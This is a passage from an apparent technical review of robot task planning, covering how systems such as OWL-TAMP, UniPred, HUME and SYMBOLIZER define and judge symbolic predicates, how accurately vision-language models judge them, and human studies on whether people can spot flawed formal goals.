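The tests check where objects are and which way they face, so they can express "near", "upright" or "to the left of". A VLM can also deal with "not vegan" by choosing which objects the robot throws away. But the tests can't check whether a plate is clean or a mug is empty, because that doesn't depend on the object's pose. The coffee would remain a problem unless the planner already had a predicate or an action for emptying the mug.

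### Inventing predicates from demonstrations

OWL-TAMP writes each test for a single request. Other systems invent predicates and add them to the planner's vocabulary, so later tasks can use them too.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that learns predicates from demonstrations. UniPred is given the goal predicates and invents the others that the planner needs along the way. It therefore wouldn't add `near` to a goal, but it shows how a system can learn what a predicate means without anyone defining it or labelling examples.

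In one of the tasks, a robot has to put toys in a box and then wipe the table. A language model, GPT-4o by default, proposes a predicate and a pattern of effects, with one number for each type of action: 1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it changes nothing. For a predicate meaning "the hand is empty", picking up a toy would be −1, placing it in the box would be 1, and pushing the box would be 0.

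The system then trains a neural network, the predicate's classifier, to judge from the robot's observations whether the predicate is true. The network's answers before and after each demonstrated action have to fit the proposed pattern. For each action, the training error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{one}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is large when the network's answer changes even though the pattern has a 0, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{one}}$ is large when the answer doesn't change the way a 1 or −1 requires. If the error stays high, the pattern probably doesn't match anything in the observations. The language model receives a score based on this error and proposes another pattern.

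Finally, the system keeps the predicates that help the planner reproduce the demonstrated plans without much searching. It can also combine them into new conditions using "for all" and "not". For example, the robot shouldn't wipe the table until no toys are left on it, a condition that needs both. In a simulated version of this task, UniPred solved 93.4% of the new problems, but it solved none when Wang and colleagues removed the part that handles these combined conditions.

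UniPred learned from 20 demonstrations for each of two sets of tasks with real photographs, then produced workable plans for 92% of attempts at new table-cleaning tasks and 98% of attempts at retrieving objects from clutter. Wang and colleagues compared it with Pix2Pred, which uses a VLM both to propose predicates and to judge whether they are true in each image. Without carefully written prompts, Pix2Pred didn't propose a predicate for an empty hand. Even when the researchers gave it the correct predicates, it succeeded in only 33% and 18% of attempts at the new tasks, because the VLM often misjudged which predicates were true. Pix2Pred didn't train classifiers on the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each system invents predicates.

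Across four simulated sets of tasks, UniPred solved 94% of the new problems. The figure was 25% when the language model proposed all the predicates in one attempt and couldn't use feedback from training to revise them.

Researchers have also defined predicates in other ways. *ExoPredicator* (2025) prompts a model to invent predicates after a plan fails unexpectedly and to write each one as Python code. In one of its evaluation steps, *SkillWrapper* (2025) uses no code for its predicates and instead gives a model an observation and a list of predicates and asks which are true. A second prompt instructs a model to correct misspelled object names and remove any predicates that aren't on the list.

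### Turning the person's words into predicates

HUME, described by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, adds predicates to the goal itself. It takes them from the wording of the request. For "Serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk", a language model writes:

```
(exists (?o ?l)
  (and (burger ?o) (veggie ?o) (hot ?o) (desk ?l) (at ?o ?l)))
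```

The planner may have no predicates for `veggie` or `hot`. A translator limited to existing predicates would have to drop them, but HUME keeps them and tries to find out how to make them true. The language model first sorts the missing predicates into fixed attributes, such as `veggie`, and conditions that an action can change, such as `hot`.

It then writes hypotheses, such as that there is a burger in the fridge, that this burger is vegetarian, or that running the microwave makes food hot. A hypothesis can include a condition for testing it. For instance, the robot has to be holding the burger to check whether it is vegetarian.

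The planner gets a checking action for each hypothesis. Most actions have a cost of 1, but actions that involve an object with an unchecked hypothesis have a cost of 10, which favors plans that check early. The planner treats every check as if it will succeed. If one fails, the language model proposes something else and the planner starts again.

Xiao and colleagues asked a robot in a real home for a zero-sugar drink. The home had three similar cans in different places, and only one was sugar-free. The robot took a can from the fridge and turned it in front of its camera to photograph it from four sides. A VLM classified it as the ordinary version, so the robot went to the kitchen island and found the sugar-free can there.

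The experiments compared HUME with planners that had no hypotheses and with planners that treated every hypothesis as a fact. In a simulated world of blocks and machines with unknown effects, planners without hypotheses consistently failed. Adding hypotheses helped considerably, and checking them helped further, whether a symbolic planner or a language model made the plan. The same pattern appeared in simulated houses and on a real robot, although the real-world test had only five tasks with three attempts each.

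The tests also show that a false success can happen even when the goal has the right predicate. One request was to find the remote control with a red button and put it in the cabinet. A system that treats its guesses as facts could store the first remote it finds, even if that one has no red button. HUME checks first, but its checks can be wrong. The VLM once mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger, so the robot continued with the wrong burger.

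If the language model doesn't give a condition for testing a hypothesis, HUME assumes the hypothesis is true. In an example from the prompt, bread counts as `toasted` once the toaster has run, without any check of the bread. If the toaster is broken, the robot could serve plain bread and report success.

HUME also doesn't let the language model give up on a task it considers impossible. Xiao and colleagues chose this to keep the model from giving up too early, and they assume that the task is achievable. The robot stops only after a fixed number of attempts. This works well when the robot is searching for a drink that is somewhere in the house, but poorly for requests it can't carry out.

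New predicates help only when the person mentions the concept that the planner can't express. "Put the mug away" doesn't say that the mug should be empty, so nothing in it would lead HUME to add `(empty mug)` to the goal.

### More to read, and more to check

These methods can express more of what people want, but a reader has to check the definitions as well as the goal. OWL-TAMP may define "near" differently for each request. The definitions in the fixed vocabulary stay the same from one request to the next, so engineers can test them and users can learn how they work.

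Its goal formula also becomes less informative. For the banana, the formula contains `On(banana, table)` and `Executed(1)`, neither of which mentions the other fruit. A reader has to look in the partial plan for the description, "place the banana near the apple and pear". The description is clear and looks right, but the planner uses the Python test, which may not match it.

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how easy such a mismatch is to miss. They asked for a mug to be upright, and GPT-4o wrote a test that limited three angles:

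```
abs(roll) < 0.1 and abs(pitch) < 0.1 and abs(yaw) < 0.1
```

Roll and pitch describe how far the mug tilts, while yaw describes which way its handle points, which doesn't affect whether the mug is upright. The test limits yaw to 0.1 radians, about six degrees either way, so it rejects roughly 97% of the directions in which an upright mug could face. OWL-TAMP still completed this task in all ten runs, but on a crowded shelf the yaw limit could rule out the only position where the handle fits. A programmer might notice the mistake, but most people who want a mug set upright would be unlikely to, because they don't know what yaw is.

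Some of the meaning is in code that the model didn't write. OWL-TAMP's tests can call a library of helper functions, including one for "near". That function checks the distance along each axis separately, so with a limit of 10 centimetres, the banana could be 14 centimetres from the apple diagonally and still pass. According to the notes for the "on top of" function, the model should also use it for putting things inside containers. This is presumably a mistake, since the library has a separate function for "inside".

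Invented predicates can be even harder to check. One of UniPred's, `P_toy_table_0`, probably has to do with a toy being on a table, but the name doesn't show whether "true" means that the toy is there or that it isn't. Its definition is a trained neural network, so a reader can only try it on examples. HUME's `veggie` has a clear name, but whether it is true of a particular burger may depend on a VLM's answer about a few photographs.

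The drop from 56 false successes to one still seems worth the extra checking. But the remaining mistakes are harder to see. Anyone who reads `(on banana table)` can see that the other fruit is missing, but a wrong number inside `test_banana_pose` looks much like a right one. A picture could help with positions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the banana task by colouring the part of the table where the robot may put the banana, and most people could judge that faster than the code.

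## How does the robot decide whether a predicate is true?

A robot decides whether `(in mug cupboard)` is true by running a test on camera images or on its estimates of the objects' positions. The goal can therefore mean either what a person ordinarily means by "the mug is in the cupboard" or whatever passes the test, and the robot uses only the second meaning.

### A mug that counts as "in" while the door won't close

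Suppose the cupboard is 60 cm wide, 30 cm deep and 40 cm high inside, and a programmer has written this rule:

```
def is_in_cupboard(mug):
    c = mug.centre     # in cm from the front left corner of the shelf
    return 0 < c.x < 60 and 0 < c.y < 30 and 0 < c.z < 40
```

Here `y` is the distance behind the front edge of the shelf. The mug's body is 8 cm across, and its handle sticks out another 4 cm. The robot puts the mug down with the centre of the mug's body 5 cm behind the edge and the handle pointing towards the door. Since 5 is between 0 and 30, the rule returns true. But the handle reaches 3 cm past the edge, so the door won't close.

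With the handle pointing forward, the door closes only if the mug's centre is at least 8 cm behind the edge. The rule also accepts every position from 0 to 8 cm, which most people who want a mug put away would reject. At 5 cm, the door would close if the handle were turned sideways, but the rule doesn't depend on which way the mug faces.

A stricter rule requiring every part of the mug to be inside the box would work for cupboards but fail for other containers. If an 18 cm spoon stands in a mug 10 cm deep, nearly half of the spoon is above the rim, but people still say it is in the mug.

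A planner may use the same rule to choose a position on the shelf and later to check whether the robot has finished. If the rule is too loose, the robot can pick a bad position, and that position will also pass the check. This produces a false success even though the goal has the right literal and the robot has measured everything correctly.

### Rules, trained networks and questions

Programmers can inspect a geometric rule fully, reading its thresholds and working through an example to find the problem with the handle. But they can't check the rule's inputs this way. A real robot estimates the mug's position from its sensors, and an error of a few centimetres can put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold when the mug is near the edge.

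A trained classifier, such as one of UniPred's networks, has no such thresholds to read. A person can instead look at its training examples and count its mistakes on new examples, including mugs with protruding handles.

A robot can also ask a VLM whether a predicate is true. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to turn literals into questions, so `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The prompts in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) identify each predicate by its name and objects, for instance `NoObjectsOnTopTable(short_round_coffee_table)`. Renaming that predicate could change the VLM's answers, whereas renaming `is_in_cupboard`, which a geometric rule checks, would change nothing. A VLM may therefore follow the ordinary meaning of a word more closely than a geometric rule does.

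A person can check the answer by reading the question and looking at the same picture. Some prompts also include a request for an explanation. In one of Merler and colleagues' examples, the model's explanation for wrongly classifying a window as closed was that the panes lined up with the frame and no gap was visible. A reader can see from this what went wrong, but requesting such reasoning didn't consistently help the robots complete more tasks.

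### How accurately do VLMs judge predicates?

*ViPlan* is a benchmark for this kind of question, with 75 problems involving coloured blocks and 75 tasks in a simulated household. A VLM answers yes-or-no questions about the starting state, then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. The researchers compare the VLM's answers with the simulator's record.

With blocks, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 98% to 99% of the time. In the household, its accuracy depended heavily on the predicate. These are the percentages for the three levels of difficulty:

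| Predicate | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `holding` | 86 | 95 | 98 |
| `ontop` | 84 | 94 | 94 |
| `inside` | 67 | 94 | 88 |
| `nextto` | 52 | 64 | 73 |
| `open` | 59 | 53 | 53 |
| `reachable` | 49 | 42 | 63 |

Random guessing would score about 50% on any of these. GPT-5.2 is a year old and newer models may have better vision, but that wouldn't settle every case. Merler and colleagues point out that "next to" and "reachable" need some interpretation. The simulator has its own rule for each, so a VLM's answer can be marked wrong even if most people would accept it. Some of the measured errors may therefore reflect a difference between the usual meaning of a predicate's name and the simulator's test for it.

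The low scores matter because a symbolic planner takes every answer as fact. Averaged over five open models, a planner using the VLM's answers about predicates solved 46% of the block problems, against 9% when the VLM planned directly. On the household problems, direct planning solved 34% and the planner with VLM answers solved only 5%, even though the simulator supplied facts that the camera couldn't see.

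A wrong "no" and a wrong "yes" can cause different failures. In one block problem, a VLM wrongly answered that the orange block was not at the top of its column, so the planner had no legal way to move the block and failed. The mistake about the window instead made the robot try to open a window that was already open, and it could have kept trying. If the mistake is about the goal, a wrong "no" makes the robot keep working after the job is finished, while a wrong "yes" makes it stop too early.

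### SYMBOLIZER

*ViPlan* asks about one literal at a time. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) has the VLM write the whole symbolic state instead. The VLM first lists the objects and their types, and then can only use listed objects of the right type in each predicate, so it can't put a cupboard where the predicate needs a movable object. The prompt contains a few worked examples and almost no other instructions.

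The planner uses a simulator, rather than a file of preconditions and effects, to predict the result of each possible action. The search prefers states with fewer unsatisfied goal literals, and can break ties by favouring states with new combinations of facts.

Azirar and colleagues score the states with F1, which combines precision and recall. If ten literals are true and the model lists ten, of which eight are correct, the score is 0.8. On photographs of real blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored 1.0. In a simulated kitchen, Pro scored 0.85, Flash Lite 0.70 and Mistral Small, an open model, 0.75.

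The kitchen's objects were small and hard to tell apart. Models also missed static facts, which never change during a task and are hard to learn from a few examples. Names based on size gave less reliable results than names based on colour. Because the model chooses from its own list of objects, if it misses or misnames one, every literal that should mention that object will be missing or wrong. The typed lists prevent malformed literals but not false ones, such as `(in mug cupboard)` when the mug is not in the cupboard.

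With Flash Lite, the system solved 60% of the kitchen problems, while the same model planning directly solved 40%. On *ViPlan*'s household tasks, it solved 92%, 88% and 40% at the three levels, compared with 44%, 48% and 0% for the benchmark's own question-by-question method with the same model. However, Azirar and colleagues describe the household's initial and goal states in text rather than images, so the improvement is good evidence that combining typed output with search helps, but not that the system better judges what a camera shows. They also treat each literal as either true or false, and leave uncertainty to future work.

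### When the robot can't see the mug

Once the robot closes the cupboard door, its camera can no longer confirm that the mug is inside. The VLM in *Seeing is Believing* (2025) can classify a literal as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. *From Pixels to Predicates* also allows "unknown" but counts it as false. But its prompt includes the previous image and the last action, which may let the model work out where the mug went.

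Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, keep a probability for each literal. They take it from the probabilities that the VLM gives to the words "true" and "false", and set it to 0.5 if the model's likeliest answer is "null", meaning that the image doesn't contain enough evidence. A new answer $p$ changes the existing belief $b$ as follows:

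$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(b) + \operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A picture of a closed door that gives 50% leaves the belief unchanged, because $\operatorname{logit}(0.5) = 0$. If the belief about the mug was 90% before the robot closed the door, it stays at 90%. Two pictures that each give 80% raise a belief from 50% to 94%, which is too high if the same misleading feature appears in both. In one of the paper's examples, a radio stands behind the robot's empty gripper, and the VLM misclassifies the robot as holding a book. A second picture from the same angle would probably produce the same mistake.

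Asking again in different words has a similar weakness. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks the VLM five versions of each question about the same image and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time. But all five answers depend on the same image, so their errors may not be independent. When the answers largely agree, the system therefore also checks whether the view is good enough, and looks for a better one if it isn't.

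Tanaka and colleagues' evidence-gated system, which opens doors before it plans, addresses the same problem for whole tasks. After each round of looking, the VLM updates a plain-English summary of what it has seen, which a person could check against the kitchen.

When the request named the salt and pepper and both were present, the system completed the soup in 80% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without the separate search, the figures were 70% and 55%. In one of 20 runs with GPT-5.5, the search caused the system to stop even though every ingredient was present. When there was no carrot, the system with GPT-5.5 never attempted a step involving one, whereas a simpler system that only had instructions to explore made about five such attempts per run.

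In the runs where Gemini found the salt but missed the pepper, it sometimes treated the cabinet as searched after opening only one side, which is something like a false literal. The simulation assumes that the robot detects every visible object correctly, so these errors did not come from object recognition. The results therefore show whether the robot looked in enough places, but a real robot could also misjudge what it saw.

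### Five literals at 95% each

A goal with several literals needs several correct judgements. If the test for literal $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ and the errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ judgements are right is

$$P = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_n.$$

If a goal has five literals and the robot tests each with 95% accuracy, the probability that it gets all five right is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, assuming errors are independent. That probability falls to 0.60 with ten literals and 0.36 with twenty. To get all five right 95% of the time, the robot would need about 99% accuracy on each test.

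The 77% doesn't mean that the robot wrongly reports success in the other 23% of cases. It reports success only if it judges all five literals to be true. If the job is finished, one wrong "no" is enough to make the robot think otherwise, and this happens 23% of the time. If one literal is still false, a false success requires a wrong "yes" on that literal and correct answers on the other four:

$$0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.04.$$

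Independent errors would thus cause far more unnecessary work than false successes. This assumes that a test is equally accurate on true and false literals, but Merler and colleagues found that Molmo and the AyaVision models were strongly biased towards "yes", while DeepSeek-VL2 tended to answer "no". A robot that relies on a model biased towards "yes" would more often stop before reaching its goal.

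The errors often won't be independent either. Glare can hide several objects at once, and a robot that mistakes one mug for another gets several literals about the mug wrong. The chance of judging all five correctly is between 75% if the errors never coincide and 95% if they always do, so the estimate of 77% is near the bottom of the range.

Errors that tend to occur together are more dangerous when several parts of the goal are unmet. Suppose the mug and the plate should both be in the cupboard and neither is. If the robot misjudges each one 5% of the time and the errors are independent, it misjudges both in 0.25% of cases. If the same patch of glare causes both mistakes, it could misjudge both in as many as 5% of cases, twenty times as many.

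Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, also multiply probabilities for separate literals, though they say the literals are probably not independent in practice. They correct for some of the dependence with rules that Fast Downward extracts from the PDDL files, such as that an object can't be in two places. These rules eliminate a state in which the mug is both in the cupboard and on the table, but they don't show which of the two literals is false.

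In their controlled comparison, GPT-4.1's most likely state was correct in every detail for 67% of block scenes, 54% of household scenes and 19% of scenes with groceries on tables. Yet in their planning experiment, a plan based on the most likely state succeeded in 71% of grocery problems, which means many of the false literals can't have mattered to the plan. Looking for a plan that would work from several likely states raised this to 80%, and a planner that knew the true state reached 95%.

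Azran and Keren then simulated a shared fault that makes a group of literals misleading at the same time. At the highest fault rate, the most likely state was entirely correct in only 4% of grocery scenes. A set of likely states still contained the true one 87% of the time, but the typical set grew from 22 states to 88. They chose the fault rates, so these figures don't show how often real errors coincide.

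*ViPlan* gives another reason not to estimate task success by simply multiplying per-answer accuracies. One task can require up to 120 answers, and $0.98^{120}$ is about 9%, but GPT-5.2, with 98% accuracy, solved 36% of the hardest block problems. Success can exceed the 9% estimate because many tasks need fewer answers and some mistakes are harmless. However, *SkillWrapper* reports classification accuracy well above planning success, partly because one wrong truth value can be enough to make a symbolic plan fail.

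An average accuracy also hides differences between predicates. Adding `(not (open cupboard))` to the goal is one way to deal with the protruding handle. At GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard household tasks, the robot would judge `(in mug cupboard)` correctly 88% of the time, but both literals only $0.88 \times 0.53 \approx 47\%$ of the time. The longer goal is closer to what the person wants, but the robot is much worse at telling whether that goal has been achieved.

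### Does an opaque test make a readable goal pointless?

Suppose a trained network decides whether the mug is in the cupboard. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it would accept a mug whose handle sticks out. Renaming the predicate from "in" to `P17` wouldn't change the robot's behavior, so the word "in" may give the reader a false sense of understanding. On this argument, the goal is no easier to inspect than a latent vector, because in both cases a neural network determines which final states count as success.

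Which states satisfy `(in mug cupboard)` depends on how the robot tests `in`, but a reader can see which literals a goal contains without knowing the test. Someone who wanted the mug emptied can notice that the goal `(in mug cupboard)` has no literal about the coffee.

Engineers can also test each predicate separately. They could photograph a hundred mugs in and around cupboards, some with the handle in the way, and count the classifier's mistakes. The result would be useful for every later goal about mugs in cupboards. *ViPlan* scores predicates this way and finds that `open` is a weak point. An engineer could replace the camera test for `open` with a switch on the door and leave the other tests alone. A single number in a latent vector usually has no meaning of its own, so engineers can't test or replace it this way.

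A classifier that makes no mistakes on a hundred photographs could still have an error rate of about 3%, and that result holds only for similar photographs. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) argues for checking each predicate's reliability separately because poor images affect different predicates differently. A test of `in` under bright light is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a robot can judge `open` in a dim kitchen. But testing predicates one at a time doesn't show how often their errors coincide.

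Replacing a test can cause problems in other parts of the system. If an engineer makes the test for `in` stricter but doesn't change the program that proposes shelf positions, the robot may keep putting the mug 5 cm from the edge and rejecting the result. People also have to agree on the right answers before they can count a test's mistakes, including whether a mug is "in" a cupboard whose door won't close.

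## Can people tell when a symbolic goal is wrong?

Researchers often describe goals and rules written in logic as interpretable, and Xie and colleagues gave this as an advantage of having a language model write PDDL goals. Experiments with people give the claim little support, because participants often approved formulas that would have let a robot fail. But most of these experiments used temporal logic, which is much harder to read than a simple PDDL goal such as `(in mug cupboard)`. They also hardly tested whether people notice a missing condition.

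### Twenty-five papers and no tests on people

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for the evidence behind claims that people can interpret formal specifications. A formal specification is a formula that describes how a system should behave, and a symbolic goal is a simple example. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency", and found 25 that made this claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research to support their methods. None had tested the claim by asking people other than its authors to interpret a formula.

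Siu and colleagues quote this formula, which a program had inferred from data, as a simple example:

$$(\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\neg\phi_1 \wedge \phi_3)$$

$$\phi_1 = \mathbf{G}_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69), \quad \phi_2 = \mathbf{G}_{[473,490]}(v_y \ge 3.31), \quad \phi_3 = \mathbf{F}_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$$

In words, if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ must stay at 3.31 or above from 473 to 490. Otherwise, $y$ must be below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Every symbol has an exact meaning, but few readers could picture the movements the formula allows.

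Earlier researchers had tested people on formal specifications, but only people with some training in the subject. Siu and colleagues describe one study in which students in a specification class read formulas in a language called Z. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

### Does every permitted plan win?

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They judged formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each formula, written in signal temporal logic (STL), restricted where the blue team could go and when.

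Participants saw the starting positions and a formula, and chose one of three answers:

- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Each participant made 30 of these judgements and rated their confidence in every one. They received a fixed payment plus 67 cents per correct answer, and the best scorer received a $25 bonus.

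On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%. But half of the formulas were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

The formulas came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested formulas weren't significantly harder either, but they were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

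Participants also had an acceptance bias, a tendency to approve formulas whether or not they were valid. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about the ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking `(in mug cupboard)` might similarly picture the robot sliding the plate aside and shelving the mug, and approve the goal without considering that the plate could end up on the floor.

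Participants were very slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both, with no significant difference. Familiarity correlated weakly with better scores (0.28), and some of these participants still did badly. An expert's assurance that a formula is correct is therefore weak evidence.

A household user would see far fewer wrong goals than these participants did. In Balyo and colleagues' test, about 2% of the models' answers to expressible requests were valid PDDL with the wrong meaning. At that rate, someone who approved every goal would be right about 98% of the time and would get little practice at spotting wrong goals. Siu and colleagues point out that real users will have some sense of how often a system is right, and that nobody knows how this would affect the acceptance bias.

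### Drawing routes before answering

*STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. In a similar game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas, this time only as valid or invalid, so random guessing would score 50%.

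The main experiment had three groups. The control group simply answered. The other two had to draw routes first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the formula and won, and to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied the formula and lost. In one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the formula. The results, without the eight people who gave up, were:

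| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The overall score was 65% ± 15%. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them weren't significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time participants took. The improvement over the first experiment's 45% is smaller than it looks, because participants chose between two answers this time instead of three.

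It makes sense that drawing routes helped so little, since three winning routes don't show that every permitted route wins. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew violated the formula. When the formula was invalid, people drew routes that satisfied it more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Some people evidently understood the formula well enough to draw routes it allowed, but never found an allowed route that lost.

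One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. In the kitchen example, that would mean asking how the robot could make as much mess as possible while still putting the mug in the cupboard. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program find them.

The acceptance bias did not recur in this experiment, since participants were about as accurate on invalid formulas as on valid ones. The bias may depend on the number of answers or on details of the game, so it may not affect everyone who reviews a robot's goal. The problem with confidence did recur, as people in all three groups were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

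### What trained readers get wrong about "until"

These two experiments show how often people misjudge a formula, but not which part they misunderstand. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied individual mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators like those of STL but no numerical time limits. The idea came from a research talk that two of the researchers attended. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

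After a first round to collect likely misconceptions, Greenman and colleagues tested two classes of students, with 57 and 11 participants, and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The two classes got 23% and 24% wrong when translating short formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. All three groups did much worse when translating English into formulas, with both classes getting 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. These results give some support to having a model write the formula and a person read it.

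"Until" caused many of the reading mistakes. Suppose a formula requires the mug to stay out of the cupboard until it is empty:

$$\neg\,\mathrm{in}(m,c)\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathrm{empty}(m)$$

The formula requires the mug to become empty at some point. Many participants thought "until" didn't require this, so they would have accepted a robot that left a full mug on the table forever. Half of the larger class and nine of the 11 students in the smaller one made this mistake. Others thought the first condition has to stop holding when the second begins to hold, so the mug would have to be in the cupboard at the moment it became empty. But the formula allows the robot to leave the empty mug on the table.

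Participants also read an "always" into formulas that didn't contain one. In LTL, a condition with no time operator applies only to the first moment. The formula $\neg\,\mathrm{spilled}(\mathit{coffee})$ requires only that the coffee isn't spilled at the start, but someone could easily read it as a rule against ever spilling it. This mistake matters for reviewing because the reader supplies the missing "always" without noticing that the formula lacks it.

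Four of the researchers' wrong formulas shared another fault. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer required the light to be on at some point and off from then on, which also allows it to flash several times before it finally goes off. A rule for opening the cupboard exactly once could go wrong in the same way, and a reader who pictured only the last opening would approve it.

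Greenman and colleagues also showed participants a formula and a sequence of states and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found signs of the same acceptance bias. People did well overall but had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

### Is a short PDDL goal easier?

An ordinary PDDL goal has no "until" or "always", and when "and" joins its literals, a person can check them one at a time. The main mistakes that Greenman and colleagues found concern time, so they can't occur in such a goal. Results on temporal logic may therefore be a poor guide to how well people read goals such as `(in mug cupboard)`.

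Reading the goal is only part of a review, however. Consider this one:

```
(:goal (and (in mug cupboard) (not (on plate floor))))
```

To *read* the goal, a person has to understand that the mug must end up in the cupboard and the plate must not end up on the floor. Most people could probably do this after a short explanation, and a program could easily display the literals as English sentences.

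*Predicting* what the goal permits is harder. The robot may leave the glass on the floor, or put the plate there temporarily. Neither action appears in the goal, so the person has to think of both. The person may also need to know the domain file, as in the briefcase example, where moving the briefcase also moves the paycheck.

To *notice a missing condition*, the person has to compare the goal with what they want, which may include things they haven't put into words. They could read both literals correctly and still approve the goal without thinking of the coffee.

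Siu and colleagues and Hurley and colleagues mainly tested prediction. They also gave participants the rules for winning, whereas someone at home has no such list and must work out what they want. The 45% and 65% figures therefore probably understate how well people can read a short goal, but could overstate how well they would notice the coffee.

Long goals and PDDL3's timing constraints are harder to review. AutoTAMP's models write signal temporal logic (STL) itself, so the results on temporal logic apply much more directly to that system.

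### Building robot programs from goals

In two experiments, people wrote goals using predicates like those in PDDL goals, instead of checking goals someone else had written. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a tablet program in which users choose the goals and a planner works out the robot's actions. The user draws a series of checkpoints and adds one or more goal predicates to each. A line between two checkpoints can have a condition that the robot must wait for.

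The 32 participants came from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and their knowledge of robots ranged from little to extensive. They had ten minutes to program a robot to help with the washing-up. The robot had to bring over a dirty cup and plate, wait for the participant to wash them, and then put them in a cupboard. Seventeen participants could open a display that showed the planned actions on a map of the room, and the other 15 could not.

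Only 14 participants produced correct or nearly correct plans: eight of the 17 with the display and six of the 15 without it. One possible mistake was to leave out the condition that the clean dishes had to be on the drying rack. The robot would then look for them on the counter and stop when it couldn't find them. This omission is much like the one about the coffee, but Porfirio and colleagues don't report how many people made it.

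The display did help on one measure. Plans from the group with the display significantly reduced the least work a person would have to do to get all the dishes clean and put away (p = 0.017). The display's effects on usefulness, satisfaction and the robot's perceived competence were too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Porfirio and colleagues tested many measures, so one positive result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

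Eight participants used the display to check or correct their work, and their plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the four objectives. Four others ignored it or barely looked at it, and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but couldn't fix the errors, and averaged 0.5.

These differences don't show that using the display well caused the better plans. People who knew more about robots also wrote better programs, and they might have been more likely to understand the display. Someone whose program was nearly right from the start would also have found it easier to correct. The comparison between people with and without the display is better evidence, and it shows a much smaller benefit.

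Porfirio and colleagues report from interviews that three participants found it hard to reason about goal predicates and to stop thinking in terms of actions. Liang, Pellier and colleagues saw a similar habit in *End-User Programming of Low- and High-Level Actions for Robotic Task Planning* (2019). Their program, iRoPro, displays predicates as English, so `on(obj, A)` becomes "obj is on A". When the task was to swap two objects, six of the 20 participants in the final analysis tried to add the intermediate steps, although the planner would have worked them out. GPT-4o similarly included an intermediate state, the open freezer, in a goal for having a drink.

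All 20 participants nevertheless finished every task, including the eight with no programming experience, though Liang and colleagues excluded a twenty-first who failed most of the tasks. The 20 defined goals for simple arrangements of blocks, and most completed the main tasks in less than an hour. Eight of the 20 said predicates and conditions were the most difficult part. People can clearly learn to use literals in plain English, but these participants could run the planner, see a wrong plan and try again. Someone who approves a goal before the robot starts may not be able to do that.

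### Reviewing what a program or model wrote

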